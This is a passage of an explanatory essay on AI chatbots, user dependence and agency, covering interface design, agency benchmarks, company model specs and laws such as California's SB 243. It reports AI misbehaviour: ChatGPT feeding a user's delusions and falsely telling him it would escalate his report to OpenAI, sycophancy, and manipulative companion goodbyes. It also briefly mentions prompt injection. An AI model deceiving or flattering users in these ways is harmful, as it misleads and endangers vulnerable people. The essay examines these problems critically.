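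Chatbots are harder to reshape. People who write standing instructions against flattery, for example, may have to keep repeating them. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) presents a prototype that lets people ask a chat program to find, organise and operate anything in their workspace. The paper argues that software should give users and their assistants a structured view of its contents and functions, with permissions attached. The risks it lists include loss of privacy and prompt injection, in which hidden text in a document or web page hijacks an AI system.

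AI can also write small programs for people who can't code. A tenant could ask for a tool that logs each repair request and flags weak points in her letters but never rewrites them. She would have more control over what the tool does and could change it whenever her needs changed, which Illich would have liked. But if she can't read the code, she may not notice when the tool drops a date, and she would still depend on AI to maintain it.

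Modifying software takes time, and many people never change even the settings they already have. It is an open question whether people who do modify their tools become less dependent on them.

### Interfaces other than chat

Chat is a less natural fit for AI agents than its popularity suggests. *Software as Content* (2026) describes it as an inherited assumption rather than a deliberate choice, and proposes that agents work with people through changing applications. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) object that a chatbot usually gives a single reply, which hides the alternatives and gives little sign that the user could dispute it. They suggest sliders, rule editors and interactive simulations, which let people see how their changes affect the output. They also want AI divided into smaller tools that people choose for particular tasks, so that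 users still have to define the problem and interpret the result.

*DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool of this kind. The tool samples several continuations of a text from a language model, works out how they differ, and turns the differences into sliders. Moving a slider changes the model's internal activations, as in the experiment with adjustable warmth. A writer can thus discover choices she had not thought to ask for, such as how formal to be. The tool combines Shneiderman's visible controls with the underlying automation he was willing to accept.

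The sliders let people adjust only differences that the model already produces. Someone could spend an hour using them to perfect the tone of a resignation letter and never reconsider whether to resign. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that typing or speaking in ordinary language is easier for some disabled people and language learners. They also say that researchers still need to test the alternatives to chat, so the case for these designs currently rests more on the faults of chat than on evidence that people stay more active without it.

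### Scoring models on human agency

Under any of these designs, companies could train models to leave more to the user if they could measure it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours, using 500 simulated requests for each behaviour and another AI model to mark the replies.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respects a user's unusual values | 42% |
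| Corrects misinformation | 40% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encourages learning | 34% |
| Maintains social boundaries | 33% |
| Asks clarifying questions | 24% |

The learning score is worse than it looks, because the simulated users had asked for guidance rather than the answer, and many models gave the answer anyway. Newer models didn't always do better. The latest asked far more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's scores for social boundaries fell from about 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models.

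Some of the scoring depends on a debatable view of agency. A model loses marks if it makes a major decision for someone who has explicitly asked it to, even though an adult may have good reasons to want a straight answer. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such cases and advise companies not to treat the scores as targets.

The newest results come from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which also produced the earlier figures on soliciting engagement. Maes, who made the case for software agents in 1997, co-wrote it. The benchmark covered ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. On learning and skill, the models showed the desired behaviour in 46% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16%. On agency and purpose, the figures were 56% and 44%. On measures adapted from HumanAgencyBench,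 they were 73% and 46%, but these scores can't be compared with the 2025 ones because the tests have a different format.

In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help choosing between a secure job and a better one in another city. The model started well, offering a way to compare the jobs and asking about money and career growth. But when the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it gave in and told them to turn the offer down. When challenged, it admitted that it had been too certain.

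Like the engagement figures, these rates don't describe ordinary use. Outside experts agreed with the AI judge in 83% of the cases they reviewed. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, reports a similar weakness from another benchmark, HumaneBench. Most chatbots in that test behaved well by default but were easy to steer into manipulative or harmful replies.

MIT Media Lab now publishes the ImpactBench results as an "AI Nutrition Label", which people can use to compare products. But a high score shows only that a model behaved as the experts wanted. Researchers would need a trial with real users to find out whether people who talk to high-scoring models learn more or make more of their own decisions.

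### Who sets the limits

Friction can seem paternalistic. Someone who needs to send a quick message about a broken boiler can reasonably be annoyed by a chatbot that first asks for her thoughts. The people designers most want to slow down may also be the least willing to accept friction. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of friction in design work, one participant copied the AI's output word for word when nothing got in the way, and rejected friction outright. The study recommends letting users opt out, because friction they can't avoid drives them away.

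A company also risks losing customers if it adds friction and its rivals don't. In the essay experiment, people who used the restricted chatbot were about as satisfied with their essays as people who used the ordinary one. This is mildly encouraging, but Su and colleagues paid the participants and blocked copying and pasting to and from other programs, so participants couldn't easily take the task to a competitor.

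An ordinary chatbot isn't neutral, because somebody decided that it should answer at once and in full. That doesn't justify any particular friction, but a company always has to choose some default. How paternalistic a limit is then depends on who sets it and who can remove it.

| Type of limit | Who decides | Who can switch it off | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The company | The user, at any time | A chatbot that opens in a learning mode |
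| User-set limit | The user | The user, at once or after a delay she has chosen | A rule that she must draft her own answer first |
| Mandatory limit | A company, school, employer or government | Only whoever imposed it | A compulsory break from approving an agent's work |

Defaults are the least restrictive design for people who want something else, and the essay experiment suggests that many people will keep a helpful default. But a company can just as easily choose defaults that raise engagement.

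User-set limits avoid most of the charge of paternalism, and there is good evidence that they can work for phones. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some smartphone users a tool that let them limit their time on apps such as Facebook and Instagram, starting the next day. Setting a limit was optional, but people with the tool used the apps about 16% less over 12 weeks. Time limits may suit chatbots less well, because they restrict active and passive use equally, and people who don't see a problem won't set them.

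Mandatory limits are easiest to defend when a mistake would harm someone else, as when a worker approves an agent's changes to patients' records. They are also easier to defend for children. In ImpactBench, models were 27 percentage points less likely to offer simulated teenagers small steps to try on their own than to offer them to adults. For adults managing their own affairs, mandatory limits, including legally required breaks, override the judgement they are supposed to protect.

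The man who asks a chatbot how to spend each day could set it to ask for his plan before it suggests anything. Any change he made to this rule would take effect the next morning. On a day when he can't face deciding, he would have to write something, even if only "museum?". If he still wanted the chatbot to plan for him after a night's sleep, he could change the rule.

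## Company rules, law and the question of responsibility

Suppose the man never sets that rule, and after three years he can't decide how to spend a free Saturday. He chose to ask the chatbot every morning, but the company decided how it would respond and may have known that people like him were coming back more often. How responsible each is for the result depends on what they knew and what they could have changed.

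### The user's share and the company's

The first argument against blaming the company is that nobody makes the man open the app. Mill would have disliked his habit, but he thought society shouldn't stop adults from running their own lives badly. Most regular users can apparently stop for a while, judging by the two-week trial without AI. A company held responsible for all heavy use might also ration a product that most people use sensibly.

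This argument is weaker if people don't know what they are choosing. Someone who starts using a chatbot for emails can't tell whether it will change whom she confides in, while the company can compare versions of it across millions of people. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes an extreme case. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words in which ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely told him it would pass the conversation to OpenAI. The company had a way to detect the problem that Brooks lacked, though the flags don't show that anyone there knew about him.

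The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. For flattery, that is the company, since OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o for everyone within days, whereas each user would have had to notice the flattery and write instructions against it. The user is often better placed to prevent the loss of skills. A tenant who has AI write her letters knows whether she wants to get better at writing them, and the company doesn't unless she says so.

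A company bears more responsibility when its users are vulnerable. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that people have special duties to those who are particularly vulnerable to their actions. *Tool or Companion?*, a review of the psychological risks of chatbots, finds reports of emotional dependence and other harm among users of general assistants as well as companion apps, so the maker of a general assistant can't assume that vulnerable people use only companion apps. But to identify these users, the company would have to monitor conversations more closely, and many lonely adults would resent being treated as patients.

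*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, describes model behaviour as a mixture of deliberate design and unintended effects. That is probably accurate, but a company that says it never intended the harm can still be negligent if it didn't take reasonable care. Many American courts can also divide fault between the user and the company by percentage.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

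OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the spec's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

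In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage on users' longer-term interests. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can raise that possibility and help them reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

OpenAI also said in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, that its models should serve the user's benefit, not revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. An OpenAI announcement quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* describes a section added in October 2025 that tells models to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

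Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), says that Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance against a person's genuine interest. Reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection" is acceptable. A programmer who asks for code may not want a lesson, but if she has said she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account. Claude can give someone emotional support while showing that it cares about whether they have other support too. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

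Anthropic's wording resembles the earlier endorsement test and has the same weakness, because Claude's advice may already have shaped what a person would endorse. OpenAI leaves the decision to users, so it relies less on guessing what they would endorse. But its new guidance on agency is a default that users can generally override, so the man with the daily plan could tell ChatGPT to stop asking what he thinks and decide for him.

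These promises mostly concern how a model treats the person it is talking to. They don't settle whether a product team should release the version that brings people back more often, or how many notifications an app should send.

Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as intended. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that people can only find out how well the models follow it by using them. Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour differs from what the company intended, including in the system cards for its models.

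Outsiders can test some of this. OpenAI publishes test prompts for the Spec but says they give only a "low-resolution view" and focus on simple, everyday situations. Independent benchmarks such as ImpactBench go further by testing how models behave over long conversations. But outsiders cannot tell from a model's replies what the company rewarded in training or why it chose one version over another. The public learned about OpenAI's target for daily users only because employees talked to reporters.

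Vague wording makes compliance even harder to check. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, criticise Anthropic for leaving its ethical terms undefined and suggest anchoring them in human rights law. That might help with terms such as dignity, but human rights law offers little guidance on whether a fifth question about the same boyfriend is in someone's "genuine interest". Two careful testers could read the same reply and disagree about whether Claude had broken the rule.

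### California's SB 243

Companies can change their own rules whenever they like, but not the law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

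The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. Everyone else who offers a companion chatbot in California must:

- tell users that it is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human
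- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services
- warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027.

If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. During continuous use, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

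Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal costs, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Most of these duties concern deception or crises. The California Legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), said the bill aimed to address "emotional manipulation risks", but the law doesn't ban guilt-inducing goodbyes or any other tactic for keeping adults in a conversation. An early version would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The annual reports won't cover these tactics either, because the law limits them to information about crisis referrals and protocols for suicidal thoughts.

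The right to sue also works better for sudden injuries than for gradual ones. Someone who has slowly stopped making their own plans would have to show that a breach of one of these duties injured them, and the law imposes no duty to protect a person's ability to plan.

### General assistants and gradual change

Shi and colleagues call SB 243 a meaningful start but think it misses most of the people affected. They want the law to cover products based on what the products do in practice rather than what they were designed for, because people often first get emotional support from a general assistant while doing something else. They think the law should clearly include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

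California's companion chatbot law may already cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts productivity bots only if they are used for nothing else, and people also talk to ChatGPT about their break-ups. Lawyers who advise businesses worry that the law covers too much. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warns that even a hotel's friendly virtual concierge could create legal risk, and Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* notes that the law may cover chatbots not designed purely for social use. The law's scope is therefore uncertain rather than clearly too narrow.

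More convincingly, Shi and colleagues object that the law deals with single interactions, while dependence builds up over months. In the four-week trial on which they base this argument, the minimum use of five minutes a day totaled only two hours and 20 minutes. A minor who used a companion for five minutes a day would never see SB 243's three-hour reminder.

They propose telling people at sign-up that AI may change whom they turn to for support, and notifying them when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. AI systems would also prompt users to share their concerns with a friend, relative or professional. Companies would have to separate emotional support from their engagement measures, limit what a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations, and publish independent audits of the wider social effects.

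Separating emotional support from engagement measures would act most directly on the dependence loop, because a company could no longer treat it as a success when users confide more. This would be hard to apply, because a request for help with a tense email can be both a practical task and a way of seeking support, and somebody would have to decide how to classify it.

Memory had almost no effect on attachment in the trial of a chatbot with adjustable warmth, so there is less support for limiting it. The proposed audits would look for correlations between heavy use and declining human contact, but these may arise because lonely people use chatbots more. An auditor who could switch a feature off for a random group of users would learn much more.

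### Addictive design in other laws and in court

New York has had a law on AI companions since November 2025. It requires operators to tell both adults and children that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours during continued use. The state's attorney general enforces the law, so users don't have to bring their own cases.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned companies from offering AI systems that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, either through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban might apply to an AI companion that frightens a vulnerable user out of leaving, but a tenant's slow loss of letter-writing skill would probably not count as significant harm.

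The EU's Digital Services Act offers a more direct precedent for regulating addictive features, though it comes from social media. Regulators there are judging the design itself, without waiting for each user to prove an injury. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme that rewarded EU users for watching videos, after the European Commission raised concerns about its addictive effect. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's main app over infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations.

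China's internet regulator addressed dependence on AI most directly. Its December 2025 draft rules for humanlike AI would bar companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. The last requirement would cover chatbots' pleas to stay when users say goodbye, which SB 243 allows. But assessing users' emotions would give companies intimate knowledge that they could also use to keep people on the product.

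American courts have begun to treat design as a source of liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her lawsuit against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. At that stage the court had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

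In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, in a case brought by a young woman who had used them since childhood. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that jurors can blame a company for its design even when the user kept choosing to return.

This reasoning will be hard to apply to chatbots. Lawyers can separate infinite scrolling from the videos it delivers, but a chatbot's flattery consists of words. A user's lawyer would call it a defect produced by training, and the company's lawyer would call it speech. The Florida ruling did not finally resolve that dispute.

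### Which measures reach the loop

Each kind of measure acts on a different part of the dependence loop, and few have evidence from chatbots behind them.

| Measure | Where it acts | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | The user's decision to trust it and return | Labels reduced trust in flattering replies but not their influence |
| Break reminders | The length of one session | No direct test on chatbots here; voluntary limits reduced phone use |
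| Age limits | Every step, but only for children | Weak, and from video games |
| Bans on manipulative features | The user's attempt to leave | Good for short delays, none for dependence |
| Audits of engagement targets | The company's response to increased use | None yet |

Telling users that they are talking to an AI corrects a false belief that few ChatGPT users hold. This disclosure matters more when a companion claims to be human, as one did in the study with disclosed strategies.

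A break reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it does nothing for a person who asks one short question every morning. The tool that reduced phone use let people set their own limits, while a break reminder is a notice they didn't ask for.

Age limits depend on knowing who is a child. SB 243's extra duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to check users' ages. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and barred under-18s from open-ended chats. China's experience with video games suggests caution about such limits. In 2019 it restricted minors to 90 minutes of play on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of playtime and found no credible evidence that heavy play had declined. Their records covered players of all ages, so they could have missed a decline among children.

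The experiment with the companion called Jessie gives the clearest evidence about bans on manipulative features. A ban could probably give people back the minute or so they lose to manipulative replies. But regulators would struggle to write it, because the most effective line, the promise of "one more thing", was also one of the least offensive, and a friend might say it for a good reason.

Audits of engagement targets would address the part of the dependence loop that only the company controls. An auditor could ask which metrics the company used to decide on a release, whether staff had raised objections, and what happened to the heaviest users. US regulators can already demand this kind of information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and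 how they monitor harm. However, a company's records would rarely show whether its users had become dependent.
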